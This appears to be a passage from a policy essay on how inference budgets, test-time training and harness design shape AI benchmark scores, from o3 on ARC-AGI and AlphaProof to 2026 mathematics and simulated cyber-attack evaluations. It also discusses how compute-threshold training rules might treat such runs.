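The price of $60 per million tokens comes from ARC Prize's first published total for the six-sample run on the public puzzles, which was $6,677 for 111 million tokens. ARC Prize gave no cost for the larger run. The programmer Simon Willison estimated it at $1.15 million by multiplying $6,677 by 172. At $60 per million, the token counts give $570,000, about half his estimate, because samples on the public puzzles were much shorter in the larger run.

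In March 2025 ARC Prize noticed that the price it had used for o3 was a tenth of what OpenAI charged for o1-pro, which Ord described as an inferior model. It switched to o1-pro's price until o3 had its own. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* reported the new estimate and that the 1,024-sample result had disappeared from a leaderboard chart limited to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. At o1-pro's price, the six-sample run on the semi-private puzzles would have cost about $20,000, twice the limit under which ARC Prize had ranked it first.

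OpenAI later sold o3-pro, a version of o3 that thinks for longer, and in December 2025 ARC Prize switched to its price of $80 per million tokens. Three of the four totals in the current table match that price, but the total for six samples on the public puzzles does not. The table lists $66,772, or $167 a puzzle, for 111 million tokens, which would cost $8,880, or $22 a puzzle, at $80 per million. The listed total works out at about $601 per million tokens and is ten times the original $6,677, so it is almost certainly left over from the March revision. It makes the larger public run appear to have cost 11 times as much as the smaller one, although it used 86 times as many tokens.

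At $80 per million tokens, going from 6 to 1,024 samples on the semi-private set cost an extra $453,000 and solved about 12 more puzzles, or roughly $38,000 for each additional puzzle solved. That figure depends on the token price. The o3 that OpenAI later released cost $8 per million output tokens after a price cut that Willison (2025) reported in June, and at that rate a puzzle with 1,024 samples would cost about $460. A rule that capped the dollars spent on each task would therefore need to fix a price list first. A cap on tokens would avoid this problem, although a large model uses more compute per token than a small one.

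The whole demonstration also used little compute compared with a training run. All four tests together used about 15.3 billion tokens. If o3 had 100 billion weights, a size chosen only for illustration, the tests would have taken about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or one three-thousandth of the EU's threshold for training. With a model ten times larger, the total would still have been far below the threshold.

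### How much of the result came from training

ARC Prize labelled the system "tuned" because OpenAI had trained it on 300 puzzles, or 75% of the public training set. OpenAI gave no further details, and ARC Prize had no untuned version of o3 to test for comparison.

Later accounts describe the training data differently. Ord wrote in his thread that OpenAI had used 75% of the public *test* set, and in an interview he put the share at 80%. ARC Prize later referred to 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which could include evaluation puzzles. Training on those puzzles would make the two public scores nearly worthless. The original report is the most specific and names the training set, which shares no puzzles with either test. Training on that set would still have taught o3 the format and the kinds of rules that ARC puzzles use, so it probably raised the scores, though by an unknown amount.

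OpenAI also gave o3 more general reinforcement learning (RL) than o1. *OpenAI announces new o3 model* (2024) reports that Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, wrote on the day of the announcement that o1 was "just" a language model trained with RL, and that o3 came from "further scaling up RL beyond o1". Four months later, OpenAI (2025) wrote that during o3's development it had pushed "an additional order of magnitude" in both training compute and reasoning at inference, and that performance was still improving. The passage is about RL, so it presumably refers to RL compute, not total training compute. OpenAI published it with the release of a different o3 from the one ARC Prize had tested, so the factor of ten may not apply exactly to the December system.

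A chart from OpenAI's launch video supports the same figure. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord interprets it as showing o1's training across three orders of magnitude of RL compute and o3's across one more, while accuracy on a mathematics test rose from about 26% to 88%. OpenAI has not published the absolute amounts of compute. Ord reports a common belief that o3's RL still used much less compute than pre-training. In his example, total training compute rises from 1.01 times the pre-training amount for o1 to 1.1 times for o3, so using ten times as much RL compute adds only 9% to the total. An increase that small would have taken o3 over a training threshold only if o1 was already very near it.

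The best o1 score that OpenAI and ARC Prize had charted was 32%, so o3 gained about 56 points at its larger budget. The last 12 or so came from the extra samples, since the model, the puzzles and the length of a sample stayed the same. The other 44 or so came from some combination of extra RL, practice on ARC puzzles and a larger inference budget than o1 had, and no published test separates their contributions. Even o3's six-sample setting used more than ten times as much inference compute as o1's low setting, according to Ord's essay *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025).

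Under a rule that applies when a company trains a stronger model, o3 could therefore count as an advance on the basis of its 75.7% score alone. Counting the 12 points that the more expensive run added would require arguing that they were also a product of training, even though OpenAI obtained them without changing the model's weights.

### The o3 that OpenAI released

The model that OpenAI released as o3 in April 2025 scored much lower. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% on the semi-private puzzles at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort, the model answered 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. At high effort, it answered 37 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize did not treat this as a score, because the puzzles it answered early tended to be easier. Counting every missing answer as wrong would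 give 30%, but that figure would reflect timeouts more than reasoning ability.

OpenAI confirmed that the released model was different from the December one, now called o3-preview. It had not trained the released model directly on ARC puzzles, though the training data probably included some of them, since they are public. It had tuned the model for chat and other products and added image input. Customers could not buy as much inference compute as o3-preview had used.

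The released model scored 23 points lower than o3-preview did at its cheaper setting, and any of these changes could be responsible. Ord calculated that o3-preview with six samples had gained 45 points over o1, while the released model at medium effort gained 22, about half as much. He told 80,000 Hours that practice on similar puzzles seemed to explain quite a bit of the difference, and that a clever harness might explain some of the rest. His guess is reasonable, but nobody has tested it. A test would require running o3-preview without the ARC training, which only OpenAI could have done.

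The o3-preview result is good evidence that a system existed in December 2024 that could solve 87.5% of these puzzles, since ARC Prize checked the score on puzzles whose answers were not public. That is enough to show an advance of the frontier if any result from any system counts as one. The result is much weaker evidence of what o3 could do for the people who later used it. At medium effort, the o3 they could buy scored about the same as Berman had four months earlier with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a search program.

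The released model is better evidence about training because it scored well above o1 without being trained directly on ARC puzzles and without generating a thousand samples per puzzle. ARC Prize noted that systems using a single chain of thought had tended to score no higher than about 30%, and doubted that a larger base model alone could explain the improvement. It suggested that better sampling inside the product might have contributed, but OpenAI had not disclosed enough to confirm this.

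Medium effort scored 12 points more than low effort, the same gain that o3-preview got from 170 times the compute. ARC Prize lists costs only for the harder ARC-AGI-2, where medium effort cost about twice as much as low ($2.52 against $1.22 a task). If the ratio was similar on the older puzzles, letting the model reason for longer from a starting score of 41% was far better value than adding votes from 76%. Part of the difference is that gains get harder as scores rise. Longer reasoning also had limits, since high effort used more tokens than medium to reach the same answer on puzzles that both solved.

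A rule that applies when a model reaches a certain score would also have to specify the inference budget. With a threshold of 80% on ARC-AGI-1, whether the rule covered o3-preview based on its semi-private score would have depended on whether the tester paid for 6 samples or 1,024. A threshold of 60% would have covered o3-preview at either budget but missed the model that OpenAI sold.

### A new kind of system or an expensive one

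Chollet thought o3 had solved new puzzles in a way that earlier language models could not, and he called the result a "genuine breakthrough" and a qualitative change. In his account for ARC Prize, a language model stores a vast number of small programs learned from text, and a prompt retrieves one for the model to apply. This works on familiar problems but fails when a puzzle requires a program the model has never seen. To solve such a puzzle, a system must combine pieces it already has into a new program. Chollet believed o3 did this by writing out chains of thought, each of which served as a program in ordinary language.

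His main evidence was that scores on the test had barely risen from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, although OpenAI had greatly increased training between the two. He wrote, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." His next sentence is about training a bigger version of the same design on more data, so he was arguing that larger pre-training runs would not have produced o3. Out of context, the quote could also be read as a claim about inference, but that would be harder to defend because Greenblatt's search with GPT-4o would count against it.

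A comparison with Berman gives Chollet some support. Berman's search around an ordinary language model had the same $10,000 limit as o3 with six samples, so the budget alone can't explain the 22-point difference, though practice on ARC puzzles might explain some of it. Chollet's description of the mechanism has less support. If o3 was a language model with more RL, as McAleese said, there may have been no separate search inside each sample, and the new ability would have come from what the training taught the model to write.

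The improvement was also narrower than "adapting to novel tasks" suggests. Chollet expected o3 to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even at high compute, while a smart person would score over 95%. When the new test appeared in March 2025, the estimate for o3-preview's cheaper setting was 4%, according to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*. The released o3 scored under 3%. Chollet had said from the start that o3 was not artificial general intelligence and that it still failed some very easy puzzles. A system that could adapt to novel tasks in general should have lost much less when the puzzles became harder in the same format.

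Ord objected to how OpenAI's chart compared o1 and o3. The chart placed o3 far above o1, but its horizontal axis was logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplied the cost by ten. In Forethought's essay, he pointed out that o3's larger budget used more than 1,000 times as much compute as o1's low setting, and that the chart never showed the two models at the same cost. Readers could not tell how much of the improvement they would get for the same money. In January 2025 he estimated that o3 cost about $3,000 to run on a puzzle that an untrained person could solve for $3.

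Ord then estimated how long it would take for costs to fall a thousandfold. Better algorithms had been cutting the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, and hardware had been getting about 1.4 times cheaper, so total costs were falling roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, it would take five years. Ord concluded that OpenAI had shown what would be affordable around 2030, rather than making five years of progress in three months. His argument about like-for-like cost holds up, but costs fell faster than he forecast. By early 2026 Land's system was scoring 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.40 a puzzle. Ord had already shortened the period by the time he spoke to 80,000 Hours, when he described o3-preview as a view of what might be possible "maybe a year or more into the future".

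Ord's view of o3 changed as ARC Prize revised its estimate of the model's cost. On the first chart, o3 seemed to perform somewhat better for its cost than o1, although he thought the data too weak to be sure. After ARC Prize raised the estimate tenfold in March, Ord wrote that o3 was "barely above the o1 trend", and that training on ARC puzzles could easily explain the remaining difference. He was more impressed by o3-mini, a smaller model that broke the trend with a thousandth of the compute. ARC Prize's current estimate for o3 is only a third higher than its first, which puts the model back near the position where Ord had thought it looked better than o1, though the objection about ARC training still applies.

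Ord wanted to see both models on the same chart at overlapping budgets, and suspected that OpenAI already had such a chart. When OpenAI released o3, it said that the model outperformed o1 in ChatGPT at equal cost and response time. It also published cost curves for a 2025 mathematics competition, in which o3 did better than o1 throughout. These are the company's own measurements of the later model on other tasks. They make it likely that training improved o3's performance at a fixed budget, but they don't show how much it did so for the system that solved the ARC puzzles.

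## AlphaProof and systems that train while they solve a task

Unlike o3, which OpenAI had finished training before ARC Prize tested it, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof kept training during its test, the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). For each problem it solved, it spent two to three days on reinforcement learning (RL) with variations of that problem. DeepMind classes this as inference because it starts when the system receives a problem and is used only to solve that problem. But it also updates the model's weights, so it counts as training compute under the usual definition. Anyone writing a rule to restrain training runs therefore has to specify whether it covers this kind of computation.

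### How AlphaProof works

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof's network of 3 billion weights, which reads an unfinished proof, proposes next steps and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search tries the proposed steps in Lean and concentrates on the promising branches.

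DeepMind first trained the network on code, mathematical text and human-written Lean proofs. A Gemini model then translated about a million problems into Lean, often in several versions, which produced some 80 million statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements in the main stage of RL, which took about 80,000 TPU-days. A TPU-day is one day of work by one of Google's AI chips.

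The algorithm discards failed attempts, so the network learns nothing from them. On a very hard problem, the system may never succeed and so have nothing to learn from. DeepMind's solution, test-time RL, is to add easier, related problems. Gemini writes variants of the target, such as special cases, generalisations, possible intermediate steps and analogous problems. Other software systematically alters the assumptions or the conclusion. The most promising variants are used to generate more, over as many as 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of the main network then trains on the variants and the target together, and stops once it has proved the target.

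### The 2024 Olympiad

The IMO is an annual contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each and two sessions of four and a half hours. DeepMind stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed its settings before the organisers released the problems. Experts translated five of them into Lean by hand. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds.

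Four of the other problems required an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini guessed 500 answers to each, and AlphaProof searched for up to ten minutes per guess to try to refute it. AlphaProof eliminated 99% of the wrong guesses for problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but only 7% for problem 6, the hardest in the contest.

AlphaProof proved problems 1, 2 and 6 after two to three days of test-time RL on each. Only five human contestants solved problem 6. AlphaProof did not solve the two combinatorics problems. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. DeepMind has published how long the runs took but not how many chips they used, so the compute used on each contest problem is unknown.

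### What test-time training added to search

Hubert and colleagues do report the compute for older competition problems. They tested AlphaProof on 258 past non-geometry IMO problems and 189 problems from the Putnam, a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates.

| Method | Compute per problem | Past IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
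| Search alone | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time RL | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time RL | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Test-time RL thus solved about 15 percentage points more of the IMO problems than the longest search, and 17 points more of the Putnam problems, but it used 1,000 times the compute. Search gained about 4.1 points on the IMO problems and 4.5 on the Putnam problems for each tenfold increase in compute. Between the longest search and the largest RL budget, the gain per tenfold increase was about 4.9 points on the IMO problems and 5.6 on the Putnam problems. Gains usually shrink as a score rises, so this slightly higher rate is some evidence that training on the variants helped. The evidence is not strong, because the largest search budget in the results is 12 TPU-hours, and search alone might have solved many of the same problems with 500 TPU-days.

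The gain also varied by subject. According to the paper's supplement, the largest RL budget raised the score from 53.1% to 72.6% on IMO algebra, but only from 13.5% to 20.3% on combinatorics. Hubert and colleagues also list 2.5 million training steps for test-time RL, compared with 1 million for the main stage.

DeepMind trained on many target problems at once, with all their variants in one pool, so the compute per problem is an average over the benchmark. Test-time RL on a single problem was a small addition to AlphaProof's training, but at 500 TPU-days each, the 258 IMO problems took 129,000 TPU-days in total, about 1.6 times as much as the main stage of RL.

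### Training on a single ARC puzzle

A version of the idea that needed much less computing did well on ARC-AGI-1. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) used Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, which they had already trained on synthetic puzzles of the same kind. For each new puzzle, they hid one of the example pairs and had the model predict it from the others. Repeating this with each pair, and with flipped, rotated and recoloured copies, turned a few examples into up to 250 small exercises.

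The model trained briefly on these exercises before it attempted the real question. This training adjusted only a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and each puzzle got a new adapter. The model then answered several transformed versions of the puzzle and submitted the two most common answers.

The score on the 400 public evaluation puzzles rose from 18.3% to 47.1%. Some of that gain may come from the voting. In a smaller test on 80 puzzles, with a model of 1 billion weights, the method raised the score from 5% to 29%, but leaving out the transformed copies cut the 29% by more than half. Combining the method with other researchers' model and program search brought the score on the public set to about 62%, but an entry of this kind scored 47.5% on the semi-private set.

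Chollet and colleagues expected test-time training to become the main way for language models to improve on tasks unlike those in their training data, but this did not happen on ARC-AGI. Land's system and Claude Opus 5 far exceeded these scores by using long reasoning or many samples from models that anyone could rent.

### Training on an open problem

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) applied the method to problems whose best known solutions might be improved. They trained an adapter for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on one problem at a time. Each run had 50 steps, with 512 attempts per step, and cost about $500.

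They needed one excellent solution and did not care about the average, so they changed the goal of RL from raising the average reward R to raising log E[e^(βR)]. Here E is the average over attempts, and β is a positive number that sets how strongly the best attempts dominate. Before some further corrections, each attempt influences the update in proportion to e^(βR). With β = 3, an attempt with reward 2 has about 20 times the influence of one with reward 1.

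The method improved the best known bound, from 0.380924 to 0.380876, on a problem Paul Erdős posed about overlapping sets of numbers. The earlier bound came from AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that searches with a model whose weights stay fixed. The method also produced a program for Nvidia's H100 chip that ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a competition.

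More training on a problem does not always help. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), a model writing code for graphics chips did best after one or two updates and then got worse. That experiment used only 320 attempts in total, compared with 25,600 in each of Yuksekgonul's runs, and its tasks gave the model frequent rewards. The paper suggests that long training helps mainly when success is rare.

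### Is it a training run?

The simplest answer is to count any update to the weights as training. By that test, AlphaProof was training during the Olympiad, even though DeepMind had officially stopped training beforehand. This fits what the chips were doing, since they ran the same algorithm as in the main training stage, on different problems. However, the test also counts solving 400 ARC puzzles as 400 training runs, each of them tiny. If an exercise has 5,000 tokens and the model goes through all 250 exercises twice, one puzzle takes about 10^17 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the EU's threshold. The test is also easy to avoid, because a harness that saves written notes between attempts lets a system learn from its failures without changing any weights.

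Developers can also confine the updates to a small part of the system. In *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), a small model learns during the task and proposes changes in strategy, while a much larger model with fixed weights writes the solutions. It would therefore matter whether the rule applied only to the larger model or to the whole system.

One could instead count only updates that the developer keeps after the task, because a temporary adapter leaves the developer with no stronger model than before. Akyürek's puzzle runs would be exempt, since each puzzle starts again from the same weights. AlphaProof's status would depend on whether DeepMind kept the specialised networks, which Hubert and colleagues do not report. An outside inspector would have trouble finding out, because weights are easy to copy and it is hard to prove that no copy exists. It is also unclear where a task ends when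 258 problems share one run and the network carries what it learned from one problem to the next.

A more basic objection to exempting temporary updates is that their results remain after the updates are discarded. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the trained model as only a means to the solution. They could delete every adapter and still have the better bound. The solutions could also become training data for a later model. The exemption makes sense for a rule about which models a developer owns, but not for one about what the developer's systems can achieve.

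Counting only runs above a compute threshold would exclude the trivial cases. A TPU of the kind used in these figures can perform roughly 8 × 10^19 FLOP in a day at full speed, so 500 TPU-days come to at most 4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/250 of the EU's threshold of 10^25. To pass that threshold on one contest problem in three days, DeepMind would have needed about 42,000 chips running at full speed, which is hard to believe of a system whose main training would have occupied 4,000 chips for 20 days. But the 129,000 TPU-days for the whole IMO benchmark come to about 10^25 FLOP at full speed. The real figure is probably lower, but still close enough that whether it passes the threshold depends on whether the rule adds up the compute for a batch of problems and whether it includes the compute that went into the model earlier.

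| Case | Any update counts | Only kept updates count | Only runs above 10^25 FLOP count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof on one 2024 contest problem | Training | Unknown | Almost certainly not training |
| AlphaProof on 258 past IMO problems together | Training | Unknown | Probably not, but close |
| Akyürek and colleagues on one ARC puzzle | Training | Not training | Not training |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues on one open problem | Training | Not training if they delete the adapter | Not training |

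The any-update test follows the definition of training compute most closely. It is also the easiest to apply to AlphaProof, because it doesn't require knowing how many chips were used or whether the files were kept. But it is a poor measure of importance, and a rule based on it would need a minimum size to avoid covering every student who adapts a model to a puzzle.

### The 2025 Olympiad systems

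A year after AlphaProof, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that had scored 35 of 42 points at the 2025 IMO, enough for gold. Both systems reasoned at length in ordinary language, without Lean, and kept to the contest's time limits. DeepMind had tried an early system of this type on the 2024 problems and called the results promising. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with three of the developers, credits OpenAI's result to general-purpose techniques for using more compute at test time.

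Neither company disclosed the number of tokens, samples or chips when it announced its score. These numbers are hard to estimate from the time limit, because a company can run many copies of a model in parallel, as OpenAI presumably did with o3. The 2025 systems were faster than AlphaProof, but nobody outside the companies can say whether the systems used less compute.

An open system from 2026 shows the method more clearly, although the private systems may differ from it. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, began with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and trained two specialist versions of it for olympiad proofs. The original and the two specialists then wrote, checked and revised proofs in ordinary language, and a separate stage with a large compute budget selected which proofs to submit. The system scored 30 points at the 2026 IMO, enough for gold. Its developers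 did the specialised training before the contest, whereas DeepMind did part of AlphaProof's training during the contest.

Neither company has announced anything that suggests its 2025 system updated weights while working on the problems. If the systems did not, the contest runs would count as inference under all three tests. In that case, a rule that treated weight updates during a task as training, and did not restrict other inference, would have covered the 2024 run that scored 28 points but not the 2025 runs that scored 35.

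## The same 2026 models at small and large budgets

The 2025 Olympiad scores came without compute figures. In 2026, outside testers published much fuller records of other demonstrations, in which they kept a model's weights fixed and varied the money, the tokens or the software around the model (the harness). On open mathematics problems and simulated network attacks, the same model accomplished more with a larger budget. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, a different harness raised the score and lowered the cost.

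### Sixty-eight open mathematics problems

In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that companies announcing AI solutions to open problems rarely list the problems their models failed to solve, and often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much compute they used. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) built a test in response, which they describe in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Tom Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, and Thomas Bloom is a mathematician at Manchester who catalogues the problems posed by Paul Erdős.

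Bloom picked 68 conjectures he considered especially interesting and difficult from 652 problems still open in August 2026. He required that a human solution to any of them deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Since nobody had solved them, no model could have memorised an answer.

Each model got one attempt per conjecture and had to prove or disprove it in Lean, without internet access or human help. The model could run code and search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. An attempt ended when a proof checker accepted the result, or when the model had used $300 or 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, one for $218 and the other for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

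The run also compared two budgets by accident. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness charged for tokens at GPT-5.6 Sol's price. Astra cost about twice as much, so the attempts that stopped at a recorded $300 had used $545 to $572. Astra also disproved a third conjecture for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left that result out of the score because it exceeded the $300 limit. With one attempt per problem, Astra solved 2 problems at $300 and 3 at about $550. The comparison is imperfect because Astra could look up its remaining budget, and it might have paced its work differently if the figure it saw had not been too high.

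The uncounted solution, which the official score treats as a failure because it exceeded the cost limit by $105, settled a question dating from 1931. The question concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different groups have the same sum. One example is the powers of two from 1 to 2^(n−1), where the largest number is half of 2^n. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that, for suitable n, the largest number can be below any fraction of 2^n, however small.

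A $300 limit implies that the run cost about $20,000 in total, or $10,000 per solution. At Astra's true prices, the run must have cost about $37,000. The third solution therefore required roughly $17,000 more, nearly all of it spent on problems Astra still failed to solve.

### Attempts, selection and budget

Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets and some with changes to the harness. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the results of the benchmark run and these later attempts for the five problems that Astra solved at least once.

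| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Epoch AI raised the limit on a single attempt, tried most problems several times, and varied the agent's set-up, so the results (2 problems solved for $20,000 and 5 for $220,000) can't be read as a single curve of problems solved against spending. Problems 1, 548 and 571 seem to have needed the higher limit, since every success on them cost more than $300. But the six solutions to problem 74 differed in cost by a factor of almost six, so a lucky attempt at problem 548 might also have finished for less than $300.

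The number of attempts matters as well as the limit on each one. If Astra has a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, three attempts will all fail about 30% of the time, since (2/3)^3 is 0.296. Epoch AI completed 172 attempts at 56 of the unsolved problems, or about three each, and none succeeded. Astra may still be able to solve some of those problems with more attempts at the same price per attempt.

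Lean rejects every wrong proof, so any success among several attempts is usable. The 56% coverage on SWE-bench Lite, by contrast, depended on tests that a programmer would not have had. The reported cost depends heavily on which attempts are included. Counting only the cheapest success on each of the five problems gives a total of $1,586, or about $320 per problem. Dividing the whole $220,000 by five gives $44,000 per problem, about 140 times as much.

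OpenAI's cost figure for an earlier set of results has the same ambiguity. In August 2026 the company announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems. It wrote that the tokens "needed to find solutions" would cost roughly $2,000 at Sol's prices, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That is $200 per problem, or about $400 at Astra's later price. The figure could cover all the attempts on those ten problems or only the successful ones, and it isn't clear whether it includes problems that Astra tried and failed to solve. If it covers only successes, it is comparable to Epoch AI's $320, not its $44,000. It also excludes the work of the people who turned the arguments into manuscripts.

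A low score at $300 was weak evidence that these problems were out of reach. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 had solutions, many of them from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That total includes work by anyone under any conditions, so it doesn't show how Astra would score with a larger budget. The other four models' zero scores also apply only to a single $300 attempt, because the extra attempts Epoch AI reported all used Astra.

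Part of each budget goes to writing the proof in Lean, so a model may find a correct argument but run out of money before it finishes the Lean version. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem filled 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result missing from Lean's library.

### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

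Astra's best runs in the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses scored 62.7% and 99.9%, and the 99.9% run cost less. ARC Prize also tested the other reasoning settings on the semi-private games. The total costs below are rounded to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's context management | Cost, standard harness | Cost, OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
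| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

These percentages compare the number of actions a system takes with the number people take, so a system that finishes every game inefficiently still loses points. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

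At every setting, OpenAI's context management raised the score by at least 35 points and cut the cost by between a third and three-fifths, so the gap is due to software rather than higher spending. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time with the context management.

In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain how the official harness limited GPT-5.6 Sol's performance in July. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again before each move. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

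OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and summarised histories, so some of the gain probably depends on training that went unused in the standard harness. These settings do not give every model a near-perfect score. They raised Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, well below Astra's score on the semi-private ones.

More reasoning also tended to reduce the total cost. In the standard harness, the run at maximum effort had the highest score and cost about half as much as the run with no reasoning. ARC Prize observed that once a strong model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, which would avoid many wasted moves. The low setting was an exception, scoring only half as much as no reasoning.

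A spending cap of $20,000 per test would, perversely, have allowed four of the six runs with OpenAI's context management, all scoring above 98%, and none of the runs in the standard harness. Comparing models across harnesses is also misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised a widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the official harness, so the fairer comparison is with Astra's 62.7%. Training a new model still accounts for a very large improvement in that comparison.

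### Simulated network attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has measured more directly how extra tokens affect performance. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI usually allows 100 million tokens per run and records how many steps the model has completed at each point in the run.

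In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs. It was still making progress when it reached the limit. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps. A chart described in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* (2026) shows that older models such as GPT-4o leveled off early, while the newest improved steeply after the first million tokens.

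AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that no model completed the full attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million, it would have recorded no completions and might have concluded that none of these models could carry out the attack.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports later tests of a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 runs and was the first model to complete a second simulation. The token limit was the same, so any improvement over the earlier version came from changes to the model. Ten runs of each version are too few to be sure that the completion rate really doubled.

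Whether progress levels off depends on the model. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined five models on the 32-step attack. They took the gain between 50 million and 100 million tokens and scaled it up to a tenfold increase:

gain per tenfold increase = (score at 100 million − score at 50 million) / log10(2).

If this came to less than one percentage point, they counted the curve as levelled off. GPT-5.1 Codex, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, had levelled off, and so had the newer version of Mythos Preview.

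The test for levelling off is stricter than it sounds, because with five runs per model, a single extra step in one run adds 0.6 points to the average, or about 2 points per tenfold increase in tokens. A model counts as having levelled off only if none of its runs completed another step after 50 million tokens, and one that is "still improving" may have gained very little. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have run out of ability, while Mythos Preview stopped at a high level, where few steps remained. AISI wrote in May that it expected further gains beyond 100 million tokens, particularly for recent models. This simulation may soon be too short to test that, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete it, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026).

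AISI and the firm Irregular found a similar effect on shorter security exercises. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026). Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the models solve about 8% of the exercises for the first time. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60.

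### Where extra tokens stop helping

A large budget helps in security exercises and mathematics partly because a model can test its work and try again. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, from the usual 16,000 tokens to 10 million, scores rose by only 0.3 points. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of hard problems with known answers, they gave models ten times the usual budget, and scores rose by about 12 points on average. That average is imprecise because they used only twelve problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

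The measured gain also depends on the starting budget. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two sets of programming tasks by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues started from the highest budgets that other testers use on the same tasks, 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, and gained only 1.3 and 0.3 points by raising them.

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) also found limits when it tested ten models on a mixture of tasks. Longer runs eventually stopped helping, and parallel attempts brought limited benefit because the models often failed to recognise which of their own answers was right. Better agents might keep improving over longer runs, but the difficulty of selecting the right answer is the same problem that held back Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 2024.

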